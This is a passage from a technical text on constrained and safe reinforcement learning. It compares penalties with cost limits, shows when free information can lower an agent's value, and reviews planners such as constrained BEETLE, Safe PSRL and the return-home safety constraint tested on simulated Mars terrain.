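With $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$ again, and no inspection, the known route scores $60 + 0.01\lambda$ and the new one $90 - 0.09\lambda$. The higher of these two scores is lowest at $\lambda = 300$, where both are 63. Neither route alone gives a return of 63 within the limit, but the traveller can achieve it in expectation by taking the new route at random with probability 0.1. Its chance of the trap is then 0.01, which meets the limit. Randomising reduces the expected return lost to the constraint from 30 to 27.

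The same reasoning works in general. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies gets the average of their returns and the average of their costs. A graph of the best return against the limit therefore never falls below the straight line between two of its points. At each point inside the graph's range, a straight line can touch it from above, and the slope of that line is the penalty per unit of cost. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Penalties and limits then give the same set of trade-offs.

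This gives the defender of the four premises a good answer to designers who prefer limits. An agent with a limit on its expected cost is still Bayes-optimal, but for a different reward. A designer who allows a 0.01 chance of the trap at $q = 0.1$ has in effect set the penalty for destruction at 300 points, whether or not they would have agreed to that figure.

### When a price cannot replace a limit

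Knowing the right price isn't enough to find the right policy. At a price of 300, both routes and every random mixture of them give the traveller the same expected reward minus 300 times cost. A planner that maximises this quantity may therefore return "always take the new route", which has ten times the permitted risk, or "always take the known route", which gives up 3 points unnecessarily. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right price solves the problem, and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only an equal mix of the three can't be exploited.

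The equivalence also fails if the agent may not randomise. The traveller then gets 60 while the bound remains 63, a gap of 3. At a limit of 0.099 the gap is almost 30, because a random mixture could get 89.7 and a traveller who can't randomise still gets 60. According to the blog post, designers may avoid randomness anyway, because it is hard to explain to a customer, or after a car accident, that the system chose at random. The post also notes that an optimal policy for a finite constrained MDP needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are limits, while checking whether some deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

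*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the duality gap can be zero for deterministic policies when the problem is continuous. Intuitively, an agent that measures a continuous quantity such as wind speed can use the last digits of the reading as a source of randomness. But the paper also warns that the set of policies that are best at the optimal Lagrange multiplier is not the same as the set that solves the constrained problem.

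The right penalty also depends on the prior, so a designer who wants to keep to the risk limit has to recalculate the penalty whenever the prior changes. With the penalty of 300 and $q = 0.05$, the traveller always takes the new route and runs five times the permitted risk of 0.01. The penalty that matches the limit under this prior is 700.

A designer can keep adjusting the weight on a constraint while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weights can ensure this. If all three places have the same weight, for example, the required policy is optimal, but so is staying in one region forever. Their method includes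 the weights in the agent's state and raises the weight of any region the agent has visited too little. They prove that the agent then meets its targets in the long run with probability 1, and that its reward is close to optimal.

The proof concerns long-run averages, so the agent can neglect a region early on and make up for it later. That suits monitoring or energy use, but not a limit on destruction, because the penalty would rise only after the agent had been destroyed.

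### Limits set in advance and limits at every belief

All of these calculations apply the limit once, before the agent starts. As the agent learns, its estimate of the remaining risk can rise well above the limit, and a limit set in advance may still allow it to continue.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and crossing rocks has a cost of 10 in wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover gets a reading of tunnel A from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. A "rocky" reading raises the tunnel's expected cost to 8, and a "clear" reading lowers it to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so before the reading, a policy of always using tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which is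 within the limit. The best policy under the limit therefore uses tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, although tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Their alternative applies the limit at every history, so the cost the agent has already incurred plus the cost it still expects must stay within the original limit, whatever it has observed. In a simplified version of the cave, this reduces the expected reward from 12 to 10. An agent that kept the original kind of limit but replanned at every step earned only 6.12. It set out for tunnel A because the plan looked good on average, then turned back whenever the reading was bad. It would have done better to go to tunnel B from the start.

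An operator watching the rover approach a tunnel that is probably rocky would surely want it to stop, even though the rover would have had an easy trip if the reading had been different. But the designer accepted an average cost of 5, and the rover's original plan has exactly that average. Which limit is right depends on its purpose. Only the average matters if the limit is a budget for wheel repairs across a hundred rovers, but the limit has to apply at every belief if it is a promise that no rover will knowingly take an excessive risk.

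Running totals matter for both kinds. If an agent used a fresh allowance of 0.01 on each new route, its chance of having fallen into a trap after a hundred independent routes would be 63%. Ho and colleagues avoid this by subtracting expected costs from the allowance as the agent incurs them. Kim and colleagues also track the remaining allowance, but their planner can give more of it to some observations than to others. The limit then holds on average over the observations, as a limit set in advance requires.

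### When free information does harm

A limit at every belief has a strange side effect. Suppose the chance of the trap is 0.01 and the limit is also 0.01. The traveller may take the new route, which is worth 99. Now someone offers it a free test that changes $q$ to 0 or to 0.02, with equal probability. If $q$ falls to 0, the new route is worth 100. If it rises to 0.02, the limit forbids the new route, even though it is worth 98, and the traveller has to settle for 60. With the test, its expected return is

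$$\tfrac12 \times 100 + \tfrac12 \times 60 = 80$$

The free test has cost it 19 points. The traveller would pay up to that much to avoid learning the result.

The proof that free information never lowers the value assumed that the learner can ignore the result and follow its old plan. A limit that applies at every belief can remove this option by forbidding the old plan. The value is then no longer a convex function of the belief, because it drops from 99 to 60 as soon as $q$ exceeds 0.01. Randomising reduces the drop but doesn't remove it. At $q = 0.02$ the traveller could take the new route half the time, which would raise the average with the test to 89.5.

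With a limit set in advance, the test does no harm. The traveller plans to take the new route whatever the result, so the total chance of the trap is still 0.01 and the expected return is still 99. No free test can do harm under such a limit, because the traveller can ignore the result and keep the same return and risk.

The penalty of 3,900 gives the most interesting comparison, because it has the same threshold of 0.01.

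| Rule | Value without the test | Value with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.01, set in advance | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.01 at every belief | 99 | 80 | −19 |
| Penalty of 3,900 | 60 | 80 | +20 |

The traveller with the penalty acts like the one with a limit at every belief. Both take the new route if the test is good and the known one if it is bad. But the penalty subtracts 39 points for a 0.01 chance of destruction, so the new route is worth only 60 before the test, and the traveller benefits from a test that removes the risk. Under the limit, a risk of up to 0.01 subtracts nothing, so the traveller gains nothing by reducing it and loses a great deal if it discovers that the risk is higher.

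The same thing happens in the cave. Without the sensor, the rover would have an expected cost of 5 in tunnel A, which is allowed even when the cost limit applies at every history, and it would collect a reward of 12. With the sensor it collects 10, so the reading is worth −2.

### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers met this problem half a century ago in chance-constrained programming, where the goal is to find the best decision that satisfies a requirement with at least a given probability. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which partial information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value.

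For example, suppose an online shop must meet demand with a probability of at least 90%. Demand is 10 units with probability 0.95 and 100 units otherwise, and each unit costs 1 to stock. Without further information, the shop stocks 10 units at a cost of 10 and meets demand 95% of the time. If it always knew demand in advance, and the requirement applied given that knowledge, it would have to stock 100 units whenever demand was high, which would raise its average cost to 14.5. If a forecast identified only two in five of the high-demand periods, the average cost would be 11.8, because the shop would have to place the large order less often.

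The replies disagreed about what Blau had found. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* objected that he drew broad conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them in detail. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) blamed chance constraints themselves. They judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" after comparing it with recourse models, in which the decision-maker can respond, at a cost, after the uncertainty resolves.

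Jagannathan tried to reconcile the two approaches in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) by using a utility function for the chance-constrained problem, and information then behaved normally. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the utility problem isn't equivalent to the original one, so this result doesn't refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan's own *Response*, in the same issue, argued that LaValle's claim rested on a misstated result and offered a counterexample. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, also in that issue, used a numerical example to show how difficult it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

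The example of the untried route supports LaValle on the central point. A penalty of 3,900 reproduces the traveller's choices at every $q$, but it changes the value of the test from −19 to +20, so the version with the penalty can't be the same problem in another form. A designer who relies on the agent to look for dangers should therefore use a penalty or a limit set in advance. If the limit has to hold at every belief, the designer should make inspections compulsory, because the agent may do better by its own measure if it doesn't inspect.

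## Limits on expected cost

If a limit applies only once, before the agent starts, a free test can never make the agent worse off. A limit of this kind is also fairly easy to add to a Bayes-adaptive model. The agent receives a cost $C(s,a)$ alongside the reward at every step, and the designer bounds the expected discounted total:

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \hat c$$

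An MDP with such a cost signal and bound is a constrained MDP. If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has a prior over them, the problem becomes a constrained BAMDP. Both expectations then average over the environments in the prior, the random events within each environment, and any randomness in the agent's choice of actions.

### The remaining allowance

Two agents with the same position and the same belief may now have to act differently, because one of them has already spent most of what the limit allows. The planner therefore adds the remaining allowance $d$ to the hyperstate. It starts at $\hat c$, and after an action with cost $C$ it becomes

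$$d' = \frac{d - C}{\gamma}$$

We divide by $\gamma$ because a cost at the next step counts for less than the same cost now, so the same allowance covers more future cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, an allowance of 5 becomes 4.44 after a step that costs 1, and 5.56 after a step that costs nothing. With an allowance of 10, the agent can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever.

Kim and colleagues built this into the BEETLE planner in 2012. Their version, constrained BEETLE, stores two functions for every plan, one for its expected return and one for its expected cost. Suppose that at the current hyperstate plan $i$ has expected return $\rho_i$ and expected cost $\kappa_i$. The planner then looks for the best probabilities $w_i$ with which to choose among the plans:

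$$\max_w \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\kappa_i \le d, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Apart from the rule that no probability is negative, it has only two constraints, so some best solution always mixes at most two plans. Typically one plan costs more than the allowance and the other costs less.

In the constrained version of the Chain, the best policy can involve a random choice. Each attempt to move right costs 1, each attempt to go back costs nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent knows that its actions fail 20% of the time, the best policy without a limit is to try to move right at every step. This gives an expected return of 354.77 at a cost of 100. A lower-cost policy is to try to go back when in the starting state, which usually earns 2 points, and to try to move right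 only after a slip has carried the agent out of that state. This gives an expected return of 295.30 at a cost of 48.8. Under a limit of 75, the best policy combines the two by trying to move right from the starting state with a probability of about 0.3. This gives an expected return of 325.75 at a cost of 75.

For an agent that may randomise, only a bound of zero rules out an action entirely, although Kim and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently low bound can do so. Under a bound of 0.5, the agent could still take an action of cost 1 with probability 0.5.

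### Constrained BEETLE on the Chain

In the main experiment, the agent knew everything about the Chain except the slip probability, for which it had a uniform prior. Kim and colleagues ran 200 trials of 1,000 steps for each bound. They also list a "utopic" value for each bound without defining the term. For the Chain, this value equals the best return an agent could get under that bound if it knew the slip probability was 0.2. The lost return can therefore be split into two parts.

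| Bound | Best return, slip known | Constrained BEETLE | Lost to the limit | Lost to learning and approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 354.77 | 354.68 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 75 | 325.75 | 287.70 | 29.02 | 38.05 |
| 50 | 296.73 | 264.97 | 58.04 | 31.76 |
| 25 | 238.95 | 212.19 | 115.82 | 26.76 |

The 95% confidence intervals on the measured returns are ±5 to ±9 points. A bound of 100 has no effect, because no policy can have a higher expected cost. Lowering the bound from 100 to 75 reduced constrained BEETLE's return by 67 points, but the limit itself accounts for only 29 of them, so the planner's results alone would give an estimate of the limit's effect that is more than twice too large. The same reduction in the bound also has a larger effect when the bound is tighter. Lowering it from 50 to 25 accounts for a loss of 58 points, twice the loss from lowering it from 100 to 75.

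The average costs were 100.00, 75.05, 49.96 and 25.12, so the planner kept to its limits almost exactly. But this was an easy test of safety, because an attempt to move right costs 1 whatever the slip probability is. The agent always knew what its next action would cost and had to learn only how much reward it could earn.

Kim and colleagues also tested the agent in the flag-collecting maze, with a discount factor of 0.95. Every action except staying at the charging station cost 1 unit of battery, so the highest possible cost was 20. With a bound of 20, the agent scored 1.02, against a utopic value of 1.03. With a bound of 18, it scored 0.93, against 0.97, and planning took about 12 hours instead of 4. Under the tighter bound, the agent waited at the charging station between its first and second flags. Staying there has no cost, so the update rule increases the allowance by about 5% at every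 step. Kim and colleagues concede that it may seem odd for a battery to charge at an exponential rate.

### Solving for the whole policy at once

Constrained BEETLE works backwards from sampled hyperstates and solves many small linear programs along the way. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, solve one large program instead. Its unknowns are the numbers $y(s,b,a)$, each of which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in hyperstate $(s,b)$. The expected return is the sum of $R(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)$, and the limit on cost is a single line:

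$$\sum_{s,b,a} C(s,a)\, y(s,b,a) \le \hat c$$

Further equations make the agent leave each hyperstate as often as it enters it, with later visits discounted. The agent then chooses its actions in each hyperstate in proportion to their $y$ values. The planner fixes the probabilities of all actions in advance and counts their total cost, so it doesn't need to track the allowance.

The exact program would have infinitely many unknowns, one for each combination of state, belief and action. Lee and colleagues keep only the beliefs that a random policy reached in 50 steps. When an observation leads to a belief outside this set, the agent jumps at random to a similar one inside it. This discards some evidence, but on the Chain the method took only about six seconds for each bound, while constrained BEETLE took 35 minutes for a bound of 25 in their rerun.

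Under bounds of 75, 50 and 25, the new method returned 315.22, 289.86 and 235.06, with average costs below the bound each time. These returns are about 11, 7 and 4 points below those of an agent that knows the slip probability. So having to learn one slip probability need not lower returns much, and most of the last column in the table was due to constrained BEETLE's approximations. The new method did worse than constrained BEETLE under a bound of 100, where the limit has no effect. It returned 339.77, while constrained BEETLE returned 355.85 in the new runs.

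Lee and colleagues also tested both planners on a grid with a cliff. The cost depends on how close the agent is to the edge, and a slip can move it closer, so an agent that misjudges the slip probability also misjudges the danger. With a single unknown slip probability and a bound of 30, constrained BEETLE had an average cost of 54.64 and a return of −104.52, while the new method had a cost of 25.99 and a return of 150.19. Lee and colleagues developed the new method, so the comparison is not independent, but it shows that a poor planner can far exceed a limit that is part of its objective.

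The new method can also be too cautious. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, with a cost for moving away from the centre. Under a bound of 30, the planner predicted a cost of exactly 30, but the actual cost was 7. The return was −3.19, compared with −0.51 under a bound of 50, so the agent let the pole fall more often to stay within a bound that was far above its actual cost.

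Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the planner's estimate of the best return. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between a belief the agent can reach in one step and the nearest belief in the set, and let $\tau$ be the slack, the amount by which the designer could lower the limit before no policy could satisfy it. The error is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,(\tau - \tau\gamma + C_{\max})\,R_{\max}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\;\varepsilon$$

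For the Chain with a limit of 50, this comes to about 297,000 times $\varepsilon$, while the return cannot exceed 1,000. The formula is more useful for showing what makes the problem hard, since the error can grow very quickly as the horizon lengthens and also grows when the limit leaves little slack.

### Safe PSRL

Both planners look ahead over future beliefs, so their experiments on finite sets of states had at most five unknown numbers. Safe PSRL, which Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, introduced, gives up this look-ahead. It is a form of posterior sampling for tasks that consist of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with the same limit $\hat c$ on expected cost in every episode. In episode $k$, the agent follows the policy that maximises reward minus a price times cost in the environment it has drawn.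 The price is $\lambda_k/\eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ grows like $\sqrt{k}$ and $\lambda_k$ follows the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \hat C_k - (\hat c - \epsilon_k)\}$$

Here $\hat C_k$ is the cost the agent expects its policy to have in the drawn environment. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if $\hat C_k$ is above the tightened limit $\hat c - \epsilon_k$ and falls otherwise. The safety margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks as the agent learns. Instead of a safe policy, the designer has to supply only a level $c_0$ below $\hat c$ such that every environment in the prior has some policy with an expected cost of at most $c_0$.

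Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the expected reward lost over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy that satisfies the limit in the true environment, grows at most like

$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{\hat c - c_0}\sqrt{|S|^2|A|K}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that the total violation of the limit stays below a constant, however many episodes there are.

However, the constant is very large. In the experiment by Kalagarla and colleagues, a wireless station chose between a fast and a slow connection to keep a video buffer from running empty, and could use the fast one in at most five steps out of ten on average. For this problem, the leading term of the constant is about 6 million. The experiment had 400,000 episodes, and each could exceed the limit by at most 5, so no algorithm could have exceeded it by more than 2 million in total. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee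 for an experiment of this length. Kalagarla and colleagues also reduced the safety margins to a twentieth of their theoretical values because the agent would otherwise have been too cautious.

In experiments, Safe PSRL lost much less reward than DOPE, which starts from a known safe policy and relied on it for a long time. Safe PSRL's total violation was negative for almost the whole run, meaning the agent had incurred less cost than its limits allowed. But a few of its earliest policies broke the limit, because $\lambda$ starts at zero and so the agent initially ignores costs. Safe PSRL is therefore unsuited to enforcing a limit on destruction, as are other methods that adjust $\lambda$ during a run.

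Kalagarla and colleagues measure violation by summing cost minus limit over all episodes, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. If the limit is 5 and the costs alternate between 10 and 0, the total violation never exceeds 5, even though every other episode has twice the allowed cost. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that all previously known guarantees for primal-dual algorithms, which adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, allowed this cancellation. They give the first such algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes even when cancellation is not allowed.

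*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends posterior sampling to problems with a limit on long-run average cost. Its algorithm is practical to run and achieves near-optimal regret, averaged over the prior.

### What the average leaves out

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish between a certain small loss and an unlikely large loss with the same average. If the limit on expected wheel damage is 5, a rover may accept either damage of 5 on every trip or a 1% chance of damage of 500. Kim and colleagues mention stricter alternatives that require the actual total to stay within the bound, either with certainty or with a chosen probability. They used the expected total mainly because it is easier to compute.

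*Safety by Design* (2026) adopts one of the stricter rules for bandits, requiring the actual cost in every round to stay below a threshold with high probability. In its model, the agent's action affects both the average cost and how much the cost varies, so an action with an acceptable average can still be too risky.

The average over the prior can be just as misleading. Suppose a traveller must keep the chance of entering a trap to 1% and believes there is a 1% chance that the new route is unsound. Taking the route satisfies the limit, but only because the traveller assigns 99% probability to environments with no trap. In the unsound environment, this policy leads into the trap every time. A different route with a 1% chance of a trap on every trip would satisfy the limit in every environment.

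If the limit had to hold in each environment separately, the traveller could take the new route with a probability of at most 0.01. Without an inspection, this lowers the expected return from 99 to 60.4. The one-step inspection lets the traveller meet the stricter limit and still expect a return of 98.6.

### Enforcing the limit in every plausible model

Recent work on learning in continuous environments tries to enforce the limit in the true environment during every learning episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) explains that a learner may collect less reward than it could while it is still learning, but it has to remain safe throughout.

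*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many models of the environment from the prior and narrows each one as data arrive. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every model. Among acceptable policies, the agent picks the one with the highest return in the average model. The agent must also visit places where it is sufficiently uncertain, so that it keeps learning. Exploration ends when no acceptable policy is informative enough.

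The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close, about 300 samples make it 95% likely that at least one is. If the chance is one in a million, the designer needs about 3 million samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can require a very large number of samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. For the traveller with $q = 0.01$, 300 samples would be 95% likely to include an unsound route, and the rule would then forbid the new route unless the traveller could inspect it.

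In two simulated tasks, this method kept to its cost limit in every episode, while a version that differed only in checking the limit in the average model broke it in both tasks. The result was similar when a real remote-controlled race car had to drive around a stack of tyres, although that experiment had only three runs. However, the agent must start with a policy that is safe in every model the prior allows, and it may never find a better one if every gradual path from the starting policy passes through unsafe policies. The limit applies to expected cost within each model, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters.

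### A floor in every round

The low-cost and high-cost episodes that offset each other in a signed total may affect different people. A user who receives a bad recommendation does not benefit when the next user receives a better one. For such cases, *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) requires the expected reward to meet a minimum in every round, given everything the agent knows at that point.

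Suppose the agent with the two slot machines must have an expected reward of at least 0.55 in every round. The known machine pays 0.6, and the first pull of the unknown one has an expected reward of 0.5. If the agent can't randomize between the machines, the constraint forbids that first pull, so the agent never learns about the unknown machine. Over four rounds it loses only 0.033 points, the difference between 2.433 and 2.4. Over a long horizon the loss approaches 0.08 per round, because an agent free to experiment could eventually average 0.68.

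If the agent can instead choose randomly, it can play each machine with probability 1/2. Its expected reward is then exactly 0.55, which the floor allows, and the loss over four steps falls to about 0.017. The agent can also keep experimenting after bad results, though more slowly. After one failure it may play the unknown machine with a probability of up to 0.19, and this limit never falls below 1/12, however many failures it sees. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The gap between the known machine's 0.6 and the floor makes these experiments possible. If the floor were 0.6, no mixture that included the unknown machine would be allowed at first, and the loss of 0.08 per step would be permanent.

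Bahar and colleagues require the agent's expected reward to be at least that of a safe option, which they take to be zero. The other options have fixed rewards, and the agent learns an option's reward by trying it once. The agent can try an option with negative expected reward only by randomizing between it and options with positive expected reward. For example, if one option has an expected reward of 2 and another of −1, the agent may choose the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which gives an expected reward of zero.

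The algorithm randomizes between any promising option and the best of the unpromising ones, giving the unpromising one as much probability as the floor on expected reward allows. It repeats this with the remaining options until it finds one with a positive reward. The agent can then mix that option with each of the others to try them all without falling below the floor. For example, if it has found a reward of 1, it can choose with equal probability between that option and an untried one with an expected reward of −1, and it will take two rounds on average to try the new one. Once it has tried everything, it keeps the best option. If the promising options run out before it finds a positive reward, it has to play the safe option forever.

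Trying the promising options on their own first wastes them, because if there are two and both turn out to be bad, the agent has nothing left to offset the risk of trying the rest, one of which may be the best of all. Bahar and colleagues prove that their algorithm is optimal over an infinite horizon when the unpromising options can be ranked so that a better one is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given reward. Over a long but finite horizon of $T$ rounds, the algorithm falls short of the best possible total by a fraction that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

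The floor applies to the expected reward before the coin is tossed. In the example with expected rewards of 2 and −1, two users out of three receive the option that the agent expects to be bad. Bahar and colleagues accept this because a floor on each option separately would stop the agent from ever trying the unpromising ones. In their model of the rover in the cave, Ho and colleagues instead include the action the agent has just chosen in the history, and the limit must still hold after that choice. Randomising then gains nothing, and they prove that some optimal policy is deterministic.

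Requiring a minimum expected reward in each round works for recommendations and slot machines, where a bad choice affects only that round. If actions have lasting effects, an action with a high immediate reward can meet this requirement and still lead into a trap.

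## Constraints that keep mistakes recoverable

A rover that can still get home has not made a permanent mistake, no matter how much reward it has lost. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this idea into a constraint that lets the agent explore freely as long as it can probably return home. The designer doesn't have to list hazards such as gullies, steep-sided craters and broken wheels, because they all prevent the return.

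### The definition

The agent follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until an operator recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_M\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $S_T$ is the agent's position when the recall comes, and $b$ is the belief over environments. In an ergodic environment every policy is safe at every level $\delta$. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate the idea with a novice helicopter pilot who stays so low that the helicopter would still land safely if the pilot shut it down. They let the designer choose $\delta$ because some very unlikely series of events could break almost any real machine, so requiring $\delta = 1$ would usually rule out every policy.

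The formula requires the agent to get home with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over recall times. This is weaker than the informal reading, that the agent can get home with probability $\delta$ whenever the operator recalls it. Suppose the recall comes with probability 0.01 at each step. A rover that spends its first 161 steps at camp and then deliberately drives into a gully still counts as safe at level 0.8, because the recall comes before it leaves camp with probability about 0.8.

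Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home, so the rover never has to carry out the end of each plan. But each new plan is also allowed the full risk again. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover could take a 2% risk of getting stuck at every step, and after 35 such steps it would more likely than not be stuck.

### Three definitions that fail

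Safety is a property of policies, so forbidding certain states or actions cannot always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and a policy that certainly ends in a trap use the same state and action, but differ in how often they use them. For example, if a ledge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each time a rover crosses it, a single trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.81 and is safe at level 0.8, but a rover that keeps crossing will eventually fall. Forbidding the ledge to prevent the repeated crossings would also rule out the safe round trip.

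The definition requires a single return policy for the whole belief because it isn't enough for a way home to exist in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other into a gully, and the rover thinks both arrangements are equally likely. In each environment some return policy works with certainty, but the rover doesn't know which one to use, so once it is in the valley its chance of getting home is only 0.5.

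The last candidate checks whether the rover can return home in the mean MDP, which averages the transition probabilities over the current belief and holds that belief fixed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rockfall has permanently closed the only road home. In the mean MDP, each attempt to get through has an independent 50% chance of success, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%. The true probability is 50%, however many times the rover tries. A planner that relies on this check will therefore accept almost any risk of a permanent obstacle.

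### Hardness and a stricter bound

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding 3SAT, a standard hard problem, as the problem of getting a rover home. The rover has to pass through a series of walls with three doors each. Whether a door opens depends on a hidden fact that is either true or false, and doors in different walls can depend on the same fact. The rover has some chance of getting home only if some combination of true and false facts opens at least one door in every wall, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the 3SAT problem.

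They therefore replace the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the mean MDP after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For each state and action, the planner adds

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_b\big[\min\{0,\; P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\}\big]$$

to the reward, where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability. The correction is zero where the agent knows the probabilities and negative elsewhere. If reaching home is worth 1, the corrected value is never higher than the true chance of getting there.

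Suppose the road home is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise closed for good. The uncorrected mean MDP gives a value of 1, because the rover can keep trying until it succeeds. The correction subtracts 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average in the mean MDP, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the bound is 0.6. The bound therefore puts the risk of failure at 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. A rover with a required level of 0.7 would reject the trip even though it is safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments.

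This bound lets the planner solve the problem in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the outbound policy, maximising the average reward plus an exploration bonus. Solutions to constrained MDPs often randomise, which made the agent wander. Whenever the plan mixes several actions, the agent therefore takes the safest one.

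The belief also has to link different parts of the environment. If the slopes were independent and the rover could learn about each one only by climbing it, it could never learn that a climb was safe before risking it. In the experiments, the rover can see the heights of the squares around it.

### The Mars simulation

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on satellite height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It could measure heights at a distance, more accurately for nearby squares. The score was the reduction in the map's entropy after 15,000 steps, which measures how much the rover had learned about the terrain.

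| Required safety level | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint at level 0.98 that used the uncorrected mean MDP did just as badly, which confirms that the third counterexample matters in practice. A level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. Planning took 5.86 seconds per step, or about 24 hours for 15,000 steps.

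The constraint also increased the share of the map that agents uncovered in randomly generated grid worlds. The comparison included R-MAX, which gives unfamiliar actions the highest possible reward, and Kolter and Ng's BEB.

### Why the constraint seemed to pay for itself

These results are consistent with the argument that a constraint can never raise the expected return, because the unconstrained explorer was far from Bayes-optimal. It planned in the mean MDP with a bonus for informative moves, so an unexplored crater would offer it many bonuses. Guarantees for such methods usually assume that the environment is ergodic.

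If the reward is information about the map, a rover that gets stuck after 500 steps loses whatever it could have learned in the other 14,500. A Bayes-optimal planner with the same goal would have entered the crater only if the view from inside were worth more than that. It could also have followed any of the constrained policies, so its expected score can't be lower than theirs.

The constraint therefore compensated for a mistake in the planner, which is a legitimate reason to impose one. Comparing the constrained runs with each other shows how much the constraint really limits learning. If the scores are typical, a rover held to level 0.98 learned 28,000 units less than one held to 0.70, a loss of nearly four fifths. The loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy would be at least as large. All the Mars scores come from a single area, so the exact ratio may differ elsewhere.

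### SafeMDP: certifying one place at a time

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids the large optimisation problem by separating what is dangerous from how the agent moves. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the agent knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know the safety score $r(s)$ of each state, which must stay above a threshold $h$. For the Mars rover, the score depends on how steeply the ground rises.

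The agent's belief about the score is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby places tend to have similar values. After some measurements, it gives every state a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and so a confidence interval $\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$. Let $l(s)$ be the lower end of this interval. The agent may visit a new state only if the state passes three checks:

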